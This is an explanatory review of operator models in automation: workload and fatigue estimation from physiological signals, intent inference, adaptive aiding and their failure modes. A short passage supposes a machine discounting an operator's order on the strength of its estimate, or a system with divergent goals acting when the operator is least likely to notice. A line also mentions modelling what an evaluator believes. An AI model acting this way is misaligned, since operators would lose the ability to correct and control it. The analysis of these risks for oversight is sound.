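# Machines that model their human operators: how they work, where they fail and what they mean for oversight

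## What an operator model is and why machines have them

An operator model is a machine's representation of the person who supervises it. It may include estimates of how busy that person is, how well they do the job, what they are trying to achieve and what they will probably do next. Since the 1980s researchers have built such models for fighter cockpits, attack helicopters, satellite control rooms and drones, usually so that the machine can adjust its behaviour to the operator's condition.

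Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, give a small example. A drone watches a road network with six points of interest. Software flies the aircraft and picks most of the route, while a person steers the sensor, looks at the images and decides whether the drone should circle a point again. People make more mistakes when overloaded or tired, and fewer when skilled. The route planner therefore includes probabilities for how accurately the operator will work in each condition, and the best route depends on them. The operator is hypothetical. Feng and colleagues built the model from general trends in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

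### Supervising a machine

The drone's operator performs supervisory control, in which the machine does the continuous work and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to a 1978 model by Sheridan and Verplank, in which a person controls a physical process through a computer.

An operator is "in the loop" when the process cannot continue without them, either because they steer it or because each action needs their approval. An operator is "on the loop" when the machine runs by itself and they supervise it. According to a Duke University project on drones, the tasks of a person on the loop include setting goals, making high-level and moral decisions, and stepping in when a situation is unfamiliar to the system. The difference is a matter of degree. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation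 in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a ten-step scale for cockpits. At level 6, the automation displays a pending action and waits for the pilot's consent. At level 9, it carries out a series of operations that the pilot can watch but cannot change. A pilot at level 9 is a spectator, since an operator has to be able to intervene.

Workload is how much of the operator's mental capacity the current tasks demand. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The conventional view is that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves the operator less aware of the situation and less able to respond when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens, a contributor to the review by Hancock and colleagues, thinks these drawbacks are far from inevitable. In a 2010 study, Wickens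 and others found that more automation did not necessarily worsen people's response to failures, and there are hints that the outcome depends on intuitive displays and good training.

### Why watching is hard

Automation can cause the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has only been watching responds more slowly and less well when they have to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits, is the classic statement of the problem. It argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable, and that they automate whatever they can and leave the person an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

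People are badly placed to do either. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target, as a novice would. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state; manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If the computer decides faster than the operator can, and takes more variables into account, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice.

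A blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies the argument to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply it to human factors engineering itself, and ask where the field's solutions (training, procedures, design and automation) increase the problem they address. An operator model is also a form of automation, so the same question applies to it.

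Bainbridge suggested some remedies that need no operator model, including a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice and better alarms. Operator models belong to another kind of remedy, in which the machine also monitors the person. By 1983, the engineer William Rouse had already proposed that a computer might track an operator's eye movements to check that they were scanning the instruments properly, or identify which kind of skill the operator was using and change the displays to suit. Bainbridge was wary of the second idea because Rouse had not explained how the machine would do it, and nobody knew how badly displays that changed automatically would confuse operators.

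By the end of the decade, the case for a model had become more definite. In *Operator Function Modeling*, Mitchell (1990) reported on a computer assistant for satellite ground control, tested in a simulated NASA control room. The assistant was meant to compensate for known human limitations, while the operator stayed in charge and chose how much to delegate. Mitchell wrote that the need for a model of the operator might be the most important design issue, because everything else in the assistant depends on it. Software that cannot tell what the operator is doing has no basis for deciding whether to give a reminder or which one to give.

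### What the model estimates

Rouse, Norman Geddes and Renwick Curry set out in the 1980s what such a model should contain. Their support system had to manage the information shown to the operator, monitor for errors and adapt its aid to circumstances. It did all three using an operator model that estimated and predicted the operator's activities, awareness, intentions, resources and performance.

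The table illustrates the five estimates with a landing-gear example. It extends a case from Rouse and Hammer's *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, which discusses how software might interpret a pilot's handling of the gear.

| Estimate | Question | A pilot whose landing gear does not show as locked |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | What is the operator doing now? | Raising the gear after lowering it |
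| Awareness | What has the operator noticed and understood? | Whether the pilot has seen the indicator, and whether they suspect a faulty sensor |
| Intentions | What is the operator trying to achieve? | Another try at locking the gear, a second approach, or a landing with the gear up |
| Resources | How much capacity does the operator have left? | Whether the pilot can also handle a radio call |
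| Performance | How well and how fast will the operator do it? | Whether the pilot will finish before reaching the runway |

The estimates depend on one another. Raising the landing gear near a runway is a mistake if the pilot intends to land, but correct if the pilot has decided to go around. So if the software misjudges the pilot's intention, it will also misjudge the pilot's performance.

Rouse and Hammer also separate what an operator ought to do from what the operator is doing. Software that has to recognise a low-thrust landing, for example, should check how much thrust the pilot is using. A rule that looked for engine damage, the usual reason for such a landing, would miss a pilot practising the manoeuvre with undamaged engines. Designers can easily make this mistake because they generally know more about correct procedure than about what operators actually do, and a model built from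 procedure will tend to classify every departure from it as an error.

### Fixed assumptions and live estimates

The design of any machine that hands work to a person assumes something about that person. The US road safety regulator, for instance, advised carmakers to consider how much time and awareness a driver needs to take back control safely. If engineers fix one figure for all drivers when they build the system, that figure is a design-time model. A run-time model is an estimate of the individual operator, which the machine updates while it works.

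Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, draw finer distinctions. An aid can adapt to a class of users, to one user, or to that user's state at a given moment. It can adapt before or during operation, and during operation it can anticipate a change in demands or react to one. Some combinations make no sense. A designer can fit a cockpit to fighter pilots in general, but can hardly be on hand to adjust it as one pilot tires. The drone planner falls somewhere between these two cases. Feng and colleagues suggest building individual operator models from sources such as training logs, which would tailor the plan to one person, but a model built only from old logs includes no measurement of that person's current state.

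The operator also has a mental model of the machine: what the person believes the automation is doing and can do. This model and the machine's model of the operator can be wrong independently. Bainbridge, citing work by Enstrom and Rouse, notes that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the pair will suffer the same confusion as a human team without a clear allocation of responsibility. Feng and colleagues recall an incident in which the operator of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, commanded it to taxi at 6 knots. Under the control of automated mission planning software, it accelerated to 155 knots, ran off the runway and crashed. A better estimate of the operator's fatigue would not have prevented the crash.

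Talking helps to keep the two models consistent. Andes and Rouse point out that explicit messages about who is doing what leave the least ambiguity but take time and attention. Inferring who is doing what from a model saves that effort. As the model's predictions become less certain, though, the operator and machine begin to miss tasks because each leaves them to the other, or they both do the same task. Past some level of uncertainty, it is best to return to explicit communication.

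### The cycle

A run-time model works in a cycle. The machine observes the operator and the situation, estimates the operator's state, predicts what will happen, and changes the division of work if the prediction warrants it.

Prediction matters because help that arrives after a mistake may be too late. Andes and Rouse describe an experiment in which people searched for targets. Their average time to spot a target began to rise about 20 seconds before they missed any, so a machine that tracked this time would have had some warning. The machine can then make the task easier, for example by filtering a cluttered display, do part of it, or take it over completely, as an autopilot does. Automation is called adaptive if it changes its own level of help based on an estimate of the operator or the situation, and adaptable if the operator changes the level.

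The estimate can be simple. In a 1979 study that Bainbridge describes, Chu and Rouse had the computer take over decisions once the operator had one other task waiting while controlling by hand, or three waiting while the autopilot was on. That rule contains an operator model, in which controlling by hand leaves the person less capacity for decisions.

Observing the operator becomes harder once the machine has helped, because its help changes what it measures. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, give the example of a system that takes over work when body signals show strain, after which the signals calm down. A system that looked only at the signals could then hand control back while the situation is still more than the person can manage. It needs to track how hard the whole task is as well as how the operator is coping with the remaining work.

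### From mission plans to brain signals

The first large attempt to build the whole cycle was the Pilot's Associate, for single-seat fighters. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, made two parallel awards of about $40 million each in 1985, to Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas, and the program began in February 1986. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the design as a network of cooperating expert systems, programs that reason from encoded specialist knowledge. Some assessed the situation, others planned, and an interface dealt with the pilot. Miller and Dorneich explain that the word "associate" was chosen to mean a highly competent machine with some authority to start actions of its own, always in the service of the pilot's goals.

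Both teams had completed a simulated full mission by 1991, but computing power was still a constraint. Rouse and Hammer tested knowledge from the Pilot's Associate interface on a recorded demonstration, which the pilot could not interact with, because a live one would have run several times slower than real time.

The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate tested the idea in a modified Apache helicopter. The program cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 after twelve months of flight tests. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how its software kept a running list of the crew's tasks, inferred changes of intention from their actions and rearranged the cockpit displays to match. By 2006 Miller and Dorneich had counted more than 15 major associate programs in at least five countries, at a conservatively estimated cost of $240 million. They regarded Microsoft's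 Office Assistant ("Clippy") as the most widely deployed relative of these programs, although its developers had little or no contact with the military work.

Associate systems deduced what a pilot was doing mainly from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. Augmented Cognition, the DARPA effort that followed, put sensors on the person to detect, from brain and body signals, when their mental capacity was falling short of what the task required. Hancock and two co-authors had already proposed in 1985 that tasks be shifted according to physiological signals, and Miller and Dorneich attribute the delay partly to the sensors available at the time. Such signals are useful because, as Glenn Wilson notes in the review by Hancock and colleagues, an operator who mostly monitors does very little that a machine can observe, so behaviour alone gives few clues about whether they need help.

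The move to sensors also brought losses. A brain signal may show that a pilot is under strain without showing whether the pilot is attacking or retreating, and some strain is normal in a demanding task. Augmented Cognition systems mostly changed displays, whereas associates could, with permission, also operate sensors, flight controls and even weapons. Miller and Dorneich found that the newer work paid less attention to letting the operator instruct or restrain the system. They recommended combining the two approaches, using a model of the task to interpret the signals.

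### What a machine can do with the estimate

All of these programs are meant to help the operator, but a machine could also use an estimate of a person's limits in other ways. Suppose the drone's software estimates that its tired operator misses one target in four. It can compensate by circling each point once more, or by leaving the hardest point until a fresh operator comes on shift. But if the operator orders it to turn back, it could also treat the estimate as a reason to discount the order. And a system whose objectives differed from the operator's could exploit the estimate by acting when the operator was least likely to notice.

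The early designers saw the risk of discounting and relied on consent to contain it. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the Pilot's Associate was to act without the pilot's consent only when failing to act would have immediate, dire consequences. The rule is sensible, but the machine has to judge when the exception applies, and it may use a faulty model to do so. Rouse and Hammer note that a model may leave out relationships, represent them poorly, work at the wrong level of detail or simply be wrong. The result can be misplaced compliance by the human if the system gives advice, or misplaced confidence if it acts by itself.

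Bainbridge's argument implies that acting on even an accurate model can make an operator less capable. If a machine takes work away from an operator because its model rates them as inattentive, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the system. The model's next rating will then be lower and may well be correct.

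## Estimating the operator's workload, attention and fatigue

A machine has to infer an operator's workload and fatigue from things it can record, such as heartbeats, eye movements and slow replies to radio calls, because no sensor measures either one directly. It does this with a statistical model, which engineers build from examples where they believe they already know the operator's state.

### From signal to estimate

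In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (Richardson, Kintz and colleagues, 2025), ten people supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated assistant recommended responses to faults, and its advice was wrong in four of each person's fifteen trials. Participants wore chest electrodes, a breathing belt, finger electrodes that measured how well their skin conducted electricity, and eye-tracking glasses. After each trial, which lasted 50 to 95 seconds, they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the assistant, their workload and their situation awareness.

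A heart recording also picks up slow drift, muscle activity and hum from the mains supply, so the team first filtered out frequencies below 1 Hz, above 100 Hz and in a narrow band around 60 Hz. Software then located each heartbeat, and the researchers checked every one by eye, which would not be possible in a live system.

Next, software reduced each signal to features, which are summary numbers such as heart rate, breathing rate, blink rate and average pupil diameter. A heart rate of 80 may be high for one person and normal for another. The team therefore calculated 23 versions of each feature, including one that subtracted the value from 20 seconds of sitting still before the trial. The candidate features far outnumbered the 149 usable trials. To choose among them the team used lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and then fitted an equation:

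y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

Here y is the questionnaire score, each x is a feature, each β is a weight and ε is the error. The questionnaire scores are the labels, the answers that the model has to reproduce. The model outputs a score on the same scale, which for workload runs from 1 to 10. Many other estimators instead use a classifier, which outputs a category such as "low" or "high".

Two numbers describe how well such a model works. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for in the data used to fit it. Q² applies the same idea to data held back from the fitting:

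Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the predicted score and ȳ the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Using only features available in real time, Richardson and colleagues got an R² (adjusted for the number of features) of 0.67 for trust, 0.60 for workload and 0.85 for situation awareness. When they fitted the weights on nine people and predicted the tenth, Q² was 0.58, 0.46 and 0.74.

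Even the lower figures are probably too high, because the team chose the features using all ten people and left one out only when fitting the weights. The "new" person had therefore already influenced the model. As a check, the team ran the procedure on random numbers and got an adjusted R² of 0.153, so feature selection alone can produce some apparent fit, though much less than the real data gave.

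### What each signal can show

Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) reviewed these signals for the US Army in *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, responds within a fraction of a second. Theta waves (4 to 8 Hz) tend to strengthen when a task demands more of working memory, but also when a person gets drowsy. Alpha waves (8 to 12 Hz) can increase because a person has stopped paying attention or because they are concentrating hard on one thing and suppressing the rest. The EEG signal is weak, and blinks, jaw muscles and head movements easily swamp it. Much of what researchers know about EEG comes from people sitting still in a laboratory and doing a single task.

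The heart tends to beat faster and more regularly under stress, and more slowly and less regularly with fatigue, so a tired operator under heavy load could produce an unremarkable reading. Posture, movement and fitness also affect the heart. It speeds up on each breath in, so a breathing belt is useful partly for correcting the heart signal. Some measures of heart rate variability need at least four minutes of recording.

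Skin conductance rises with sweating and is a fairly direct sign of arousal. It responds one to four seconds after an event, and the response looks much the same whether the cause is attention, anxiety or anger.

The pupil widens by roughly 0.1 to 1 millimetre under mental load, but its ordinary diameter ranges from 2 to 8 millimetres and changes with the light. There is no accepted model for subtracting the effect of light in a real scene. Gaze tracking shows where the operator looked, which is some evidence of what they were thinking about, but a fixation longer than about 900 milliseconds may be an empty stare. To measure sleepiness, researchers often use the share of time that the eyes are more than 80% closed, but this can miss an operator whose mind is wandering while their eyes are open.

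Control inputs and task performance are closer to what a supervisor of the system cares about. Examples are joystick error, steering force, reaction time and the time taken to notice a warning. But performance has to decline before it reveals a problem, and tired people often keep up their main task by trying harder. These measures are also specific to a task, so a change of procedure can make them invalid.

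Fatigue has at least two forms. Active fatigue follows long periods of high workload, while passive fatigue follows monotonous work such as watching automation. Performance declines in both, but giving the operator less to do is unlikely to relieve passive fatigue. *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues, 2026) found that student pilots' skin conductance and skin temperature rose steadily across real training flights, and that the pilots reported more exhaustion afterwards. This pattern fits accumulating fatigue, although a warm cockpit could also raise both skin measures.

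Since each signal responds to several states, Neubauer and colleagues recommend combining them. If heart rate, pupils and reaction times all point to overload, explanations that apply to only one of them become less likely. Duffy and Feltman (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Operator State Detection using Physiological Measures*, examined 32 studies relevant to Army aviators and judged EEG and eye measures the most promising. Many of the samples were small, and nobody knew how well some of the sensors would work in a helicopter, with its vibration and extreme temperatures. Only two of the sixteen workload studies had built and tested classifiers. One of these tried thirteen classifiers on 21 men in a flight simulator, and accuracy ranged from 46% to 100%.

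### What counts as overload

An estimator can be no better than its labels, and researchers do not agree on what the labels should be. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies of workload estimation. Of these, 41 based their labels on task difficulty or performance, 21 used questionnaires, and the rest used rules, clustering or some mixture.

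These definitions can contradict one another. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) gave 72 students four simultaneous tasks modelled on cockpit work, at low, moderate and high load. As the load rose, the students got worse at keeping a cursor on target and, at the highest load, at managing fuel. Their reactions slowed, but their accuracy in answering radio calls improved at each step. They rated the harder blocks as more demanding. Labelling workload by radio accuracy would therefore rank the most demanding block as the easiest.

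Questionnaire ratings can also be ambiguous. In three trials of the spacecraft experiment, participants gave the maximum workload rating because the unreliable assistant had made the task impossible to complete, and Richardson and colleagues removed those trials from the workload data. A rating given at the end of a task also cannot show when the person was overloaded. According to Das and colleagues, the usual result is a model that can distinguish easy conditions from hard ones but cannot follow rapid changes in demand.

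Task difficulty is convenient because the experimenter controls it, but it doesn't show how hard the task is for a particular person. The same flight may overload a novice and bore an expert. A model can also learn to recognise the task instead of the strain. In the webcam data collected by Sale and colleagues, mouths moved more at high load, probably because there were more radio calls to answer, and heads tilted down, probably because participants were looking at the keyboard. Both movements help to classify the load. But a machine that sends the radio calls can count them without a camera, and it still lacks any indication of how the operator is coping with them.

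Work from 2026 has not settled how to label workload. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026) labelled the workload of eleven people by whether their task condition was easy or hard. The experimenters also collected workload questionnaires but did not check whether the model's output agreed with them. *Synheart Capacity* (2026), a study of signals from wearable sensors, omitted the effort labels for a condition in which people were interrupted, because it was theoretically unclear what those labels should be. Leaving them out improved the classification of effort by 7.3%, but a monitor in live use will still encounter interrupted operators.

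### Asking what the operator knows

Situation awareness is easier to label than workload in one respect, because questions about the world have right answers. In a freeze-probe test, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator what was happening.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used this method with 31 people doing a set of simulated aircraft tasks. They froze the 24-minute session twelve times, at unpredictable intervals, and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. Six questions tested perception, such as whether a certain pump was on, six tested comprehension, such as whether the fuel in a tank was increasing, and six tested projection, such as whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds if nobody touched the pumps. Guessing gets half of such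 questions right, so a single set gives a noisy score. The researchers corrected for the difficulty of each question and averaged the scores over three consecutive freezes.

Nobody can freeze a real flight, so the probes serve as labels for training a model that works from sensors. Sensors recorded the participants' brain activity, brain blood flow, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. On held-back trials, Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Combining the predictions of separate models for each sensor raised these to 0.21, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41. The researchers also shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the recordings, and none of 50 such attempts did as well as the real data, so the signals do contain information about situation awareness. The average error was still at least 0.6 of a standard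 deviation, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough yet for a system that intervenes in real time.

Their test also does not show how well the model works on new operators, because every participant contributed data to both the training and the test sets. The averaging may have raised the model's test performance a little further. Neighbouring averages share two of their three scores, so the training labels already contained some of the information in the test labels.

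The spacecraft study's Q² of 0.74 for situation awareness looks much better, but its labels were the participants' own ratings. People who miss a fault don't know they missed it, so they may rate their awareness highly. Each person's ratings also varied little, which makes them easier to predict. The two experiments differed in tasks, sensors and much else, so they can be compared only loosely. Still, we would expect this difference if how aware people feel is easier to predict than what they actually know.

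### New people, new days, new tasks

Das and colleagues found that classifiers averaged 85.6% accuracy in 44 studies that tested them on the same people who had supplied their training data, and 80.3% in 13 studies that tested them on new people. The two averages come from different experiments, and some of the best results with new people come from small samples and simple tasks, so the modest gap may be misleading. The highest accuracy with new people, 98.66%, came from ten men doing a memory exercise.

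The drop can be much larger within a single experiment. Sale and colleagues' webcam classifier reached 85% accuracy when they randomly assigned one-minute video clips to training and testing, but only 43% on people it had not been trained on. Guessing among the three load levels would give 33%. Part of the gap arises because the clips overlapped by half. Many test clips shared 30 seconds of footage with a training clip, so the 85% partly reflects recognition of near-duplicates. Simple performance measures did better than the webcam on new people, at 51%.

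One answer is to calibrate the model for each operator. With two one-minute segments of the operator's data per load level, the webcam model reached 50%, and with eleven it reached 73%. The 73% is an average across participants, whose individual results ranged from 23% to 98%. Calibration also has to take place during the real work. Models trained only on short practice blocks of the same tasks, recorded earlier in the same visit, scored 37% on the main session. Recording each operator also raises privacy questions.

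Newer methods try to avoid calibration by searching for patterns that hold across people. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) describes an EEG model tested on three datasets, one of them from air traffic controllers. Each person's data was tested with a model trained only on the other people. The model improved on earlier methods by an average of 5.15% in macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false ones and gives each workload level equal weight. The wearable-sensor model in *Synheart Capacity* had an average balanced accuracy of 71% on 21 people left out of its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. Both results are for new people doing a task that was in the training data.

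Models also do worse on recordings from another day, even when the people and the procedure are the same. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports this for every model it tested on passengers judging whether a situation was dangerous. Judging danger is a different state from workload, but it involves the same kind of signal. On the session from another day, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 77%, and the weakest, at 54%, was close to guessing.

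Changing the task may reduce accuracy the most. In one study that Das and colleagues describe, accuracy fell from 95% within a level of difficulty to 72% across levels and 54% across tasks. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used blood flow in the brains of people watching or controlling a software agent to estimate how well the agent was performing. It also reports little success across conditions and participants.

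A working system may face several of these changes together. In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) trained an EEG classifier on six novice military pilots who changed speed in a simulator, with or without an extra memory task. The classifier was 78% accurate on held-out data. They then used it, without calibration, to set the difficulty for fifteen other pilots. The two exercises were a change of speed and a full turn, and visibility ranged from clear to heavy fog. Performance and reported workload were no better than with a fixed sequence of difficulties. The result does not show whether the estimates were wrong or whether adjusting the difficulty made no difference.

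### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that transfers well still has to contend with the rarity of what it is looking for. Suppose that an operator is overloaded 5% of the time. The monitor has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of overloaded minutes, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 minutes, 50 are overloaded and the monitor flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 normal minutes. Of its 140 alarms, 45 are true:

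0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

In an eight-hour shift, that comes to about 22 true alarms and 46 false ones. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, which is closer to the average accuracy on new people, only 17% of alarms would be true.

Laboratory results hide this problem because experimenters make overload common. In the study by van Weelden and colleagues, half of the training trials were high-workload. At that rate, 90% of the alarms from the same hypothetical monitor would be true. If overload filled only 5% of the time, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.5% to match that.

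Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for more evidence. The table shows what happens if the monitor makes a separate estimate every minute and sounds an alarm only when enough recent estimates agree. This assumes that the operator's state stays constant and that errors in different estimates are independent.

| Alarm rule | Overload detected | False alarm rate when load is normal | Share of alarms that are true | Earliest alarm after overload begins |
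|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 90% | 10% | 32% | 1 minute |
| Two of the last three | 97% | 2.8% | 65% | 2 minutes |
| Three of the last five | 99% | 0.9% | 86% | 3 minutes |

The improvement comes with a delay. The slowdown in Andes and Rouse's target-spotting experiment gave only about 20 seconds' warning, so an alarm after three minutes would come far too late. The three-of-five rule would also miss a two-minute overload more often than not. Some estimators are already slow. The flight-training system needed 120 seconds of EEG for each estimate, and the averaged scores for situation awareness covered 4.5 to 7.5 minutes of work.

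The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. If an operator's normal heart rate or facial movements resemble another person's overload, the monitor will make the same mistake every minute, and averaging will only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Correcting that kind of error requires a better baseline for the individual or a different signal.

An alarm that is right 32% of the time is still informative, because the operator is overloaded only 5% of the time overall. It may justify holding back a routine message for a minute, where a mistake would do little harm. It is a poor reason to take a task away from the operator or to give less weight to an order, because about two in three alarms are false.

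## Inferring what the operator intends

Intent inference is the attempt to work out an operator's goal or plan from their actions and the context. In the landing-gear example, it would help the software judge whether the pilot had made a mistake or decided to go around. Engineers have mainly used two methods. One looks for a known plan that would explain the actions, and the other gives each possible goal a probability and updates it as the operator acts.

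### Matching actions to known plans

Plan recognition works best in jobs with well-rehearsed procedures. Designers build a library of the goals an operator may have, the plans that serve each goal and the actions in each plan. The software then searches the library for a plan that fits what the operator has just done. Geddes, who helped to specify the operator model of the 1980s, developed the approach for associate systems. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020), a US Air Force dissertation, describes these systems as reasoning over a graph that connects goals to methods of achieving them.

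Mitchell's satellite-control assistant, OFMspert, for example, uses a library that divides broad functions, such as making up for a scheduling failure, into subfunctions, tasks and finally single commands or display requests. If the automatic schedule assigns a satellite pass to a broken computer, the software predicts that the operator will identify the faulty component, look for a replacement and connect it. When the operator requests a display, the software links the request to every current task it might serve. If another mission also needs equipment, the request may count towards both jobs until a later command shows which one the operator intended.

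When an action fits no current task, OFMspert keeps it on a list of problems and checks it again as new events arrive, since a later action may explain an earlier one. It also delays deleting anything, because discarding a relevant action too early could lead it to infer wrongly that the operator had skipped a step.

Mitchell reports two tests of OFMspert's interpretations. In one, an expert studied logs of 30 hours of work by ten operators and judged what each action was for. In the other, two operators explained their actions aloud while they ran the simulated control room. OFMspert's interpretations compared well with the expert's judgments and the operators' explanations, especially for the commands that configured equipment. Many of the mismatches arose because the designers had left planning and browsing out of the library, so the software could not explain why an operator was looking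 up information for a later event. The spoken explanations are better evidence, since an expert who reads logs is also inferring intentions, but they came from only two people.

Schneider points out that associate systems are also built on the assumption that operators want to reach their goals by the methods the designers put in the plan library's graph. The graph is opaque to the user, so an operator who works differently will find it hard to see why the system inferred the wrong intention, or to correct it.

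### What the helicopter pilots saw

The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate addressed part of this problem by displaying the inferred tasks. Before take-off, the software received a network of tasks representing the mission plan. In flight, it compared the crew's actions with templates. If the pilot dodged, swung a weapon round and began certain radio calls, the software could infer that the crew had met an enemy, even when the threat was small-arms fire that no sensor could detect. It then started a task called "actions on contact", and the map showed threats instead of navigation symbols. A false inference could therefore hide navigation symbols that the pilot was using.

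Each pilot had four small illuminated buttons, which showed the current mission context and the most important task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot could press the buttons to override an inferred task and enter the right one.

Miller reports that eight pilots rated the system after flying simulated missions. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they gave 4.15 for how often the software recognised "actions on contact" when it should have. They gave 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it started that task when they meant to continue past the threat. They rated the four displays between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use", though some complained of too little training with them. The scores are the pilots' impressions, and Miller does not give a count of right and wrong inferences. The simulation included intent estimation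 only for "actions on contact", and the team still wanted the software to get better at distinguishing that task from a deliberate attack.

### Weighing goals by probability

Plan matching may leave several goals that would all explain an action. Bayesian inference ranks them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the machine sees any actions, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The term P(actions | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would act this way, so the machine needs a model of how people choose. The most common one is

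P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality. The number β represents how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose a drone operator is heading for target A or target B, and the two are equally likely. A turn toward A is worth 1 if A is the goal and 0 if B is, and the reverse holds for a turn toward B. The operator turns toward A. A person who wanted A would do this with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and a person who wanted B would do it by mistake with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). Because the two goals started out equal, the probability that the goal is A is now

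P(A | turn toward A) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

This probability is 73% if β is 1 and 95% if β is 3. The operator has done the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the machine's assumption about the operator's competence. A machine that assumes β = 1 needs three turns toward A to become as confident as a machine that assumes β = 3 is after one.

A machine that wrongly estimates an operator's condition can therefore also get their goal wrong. If it lowers β because it wrongly infers the operator is tired, it will give too little weight to deliberate actions. The same formula can be applied to other hidden states, including what an evaluator believes.

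High confidence can also be misplaced. *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information* (2026) monitored a Bayesian estimator of operators' goals in a scenario where the goals switched. The estimator ranked the wrong goal first at the start of all 60 periods, and in 42 of them it gave that goal a probability above 70%. It then recovered as evidence built up. The monitoring signal was low just after a switch and rose only in the middle of the period, so it gave little warning when the estimate was worst.

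### What counts as a goal

Both methods can choose only among the possibilities designers give them. An intention can also be described at several levels. For example, an operator who picks up a cup may want to wash it or put it away. *I See What You Want* (2026) therefore proposes that a robot separately predict the current action and the mission it serves, so that researchers can check whether the robot recognised the action but misjudged its purpose.

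Schneider separates what an operator intends to do from how they want it done. Most research has dealt with the "what". Two drone pilots may both want to inspect a building, for example, but one may care most about speed and the other about staying out of sight. Schneider had operators of simulated remotely piloted aircraft rank such qualities, and used an algorithm to estimate their rankings from data about the situation and the operator. The estimates were acceptably accurate by a rule of thumb.

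*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) brings these levels together in a search-and-rescue simulator, where one operator supervises a drone and a ground robot. The framework's six levels run from the meaning of the situation, through goals, priorities and general plans, down to commands and physical movements. In the example mission, the operator finds a survivor through the ground robot's camera and speeds up, but then meets debris. The operator backs away, decides not to call on the drone, to save time, judges the obstacle dangerous and steers round it slowly.

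The simulator logs camera choices, sensor use, route decisions and speed. Such a log shows that the operator did not use the drone, but "to save time" is an interpretation. The operator might also have distrusted the drone or forgotten that it was available, and the drone should respond differently in each case. Prem Maben and colleagues are still developing the Bayesian inference that would weigh these explanations, and they have so far shown one example mission and no measure of accuracy.

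### Combining the operator's commands with the machine's

In shared control, a machine acts on its estimate of intent while the operator is still steering. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, distinguish two designs. A switching system gives control to either the person or the machine. A blending system mixes their commands, usually by a formula like this one:

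u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_machine

Here u is the command the robot carries out, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, rises as the machine becomes more confident about the goal.

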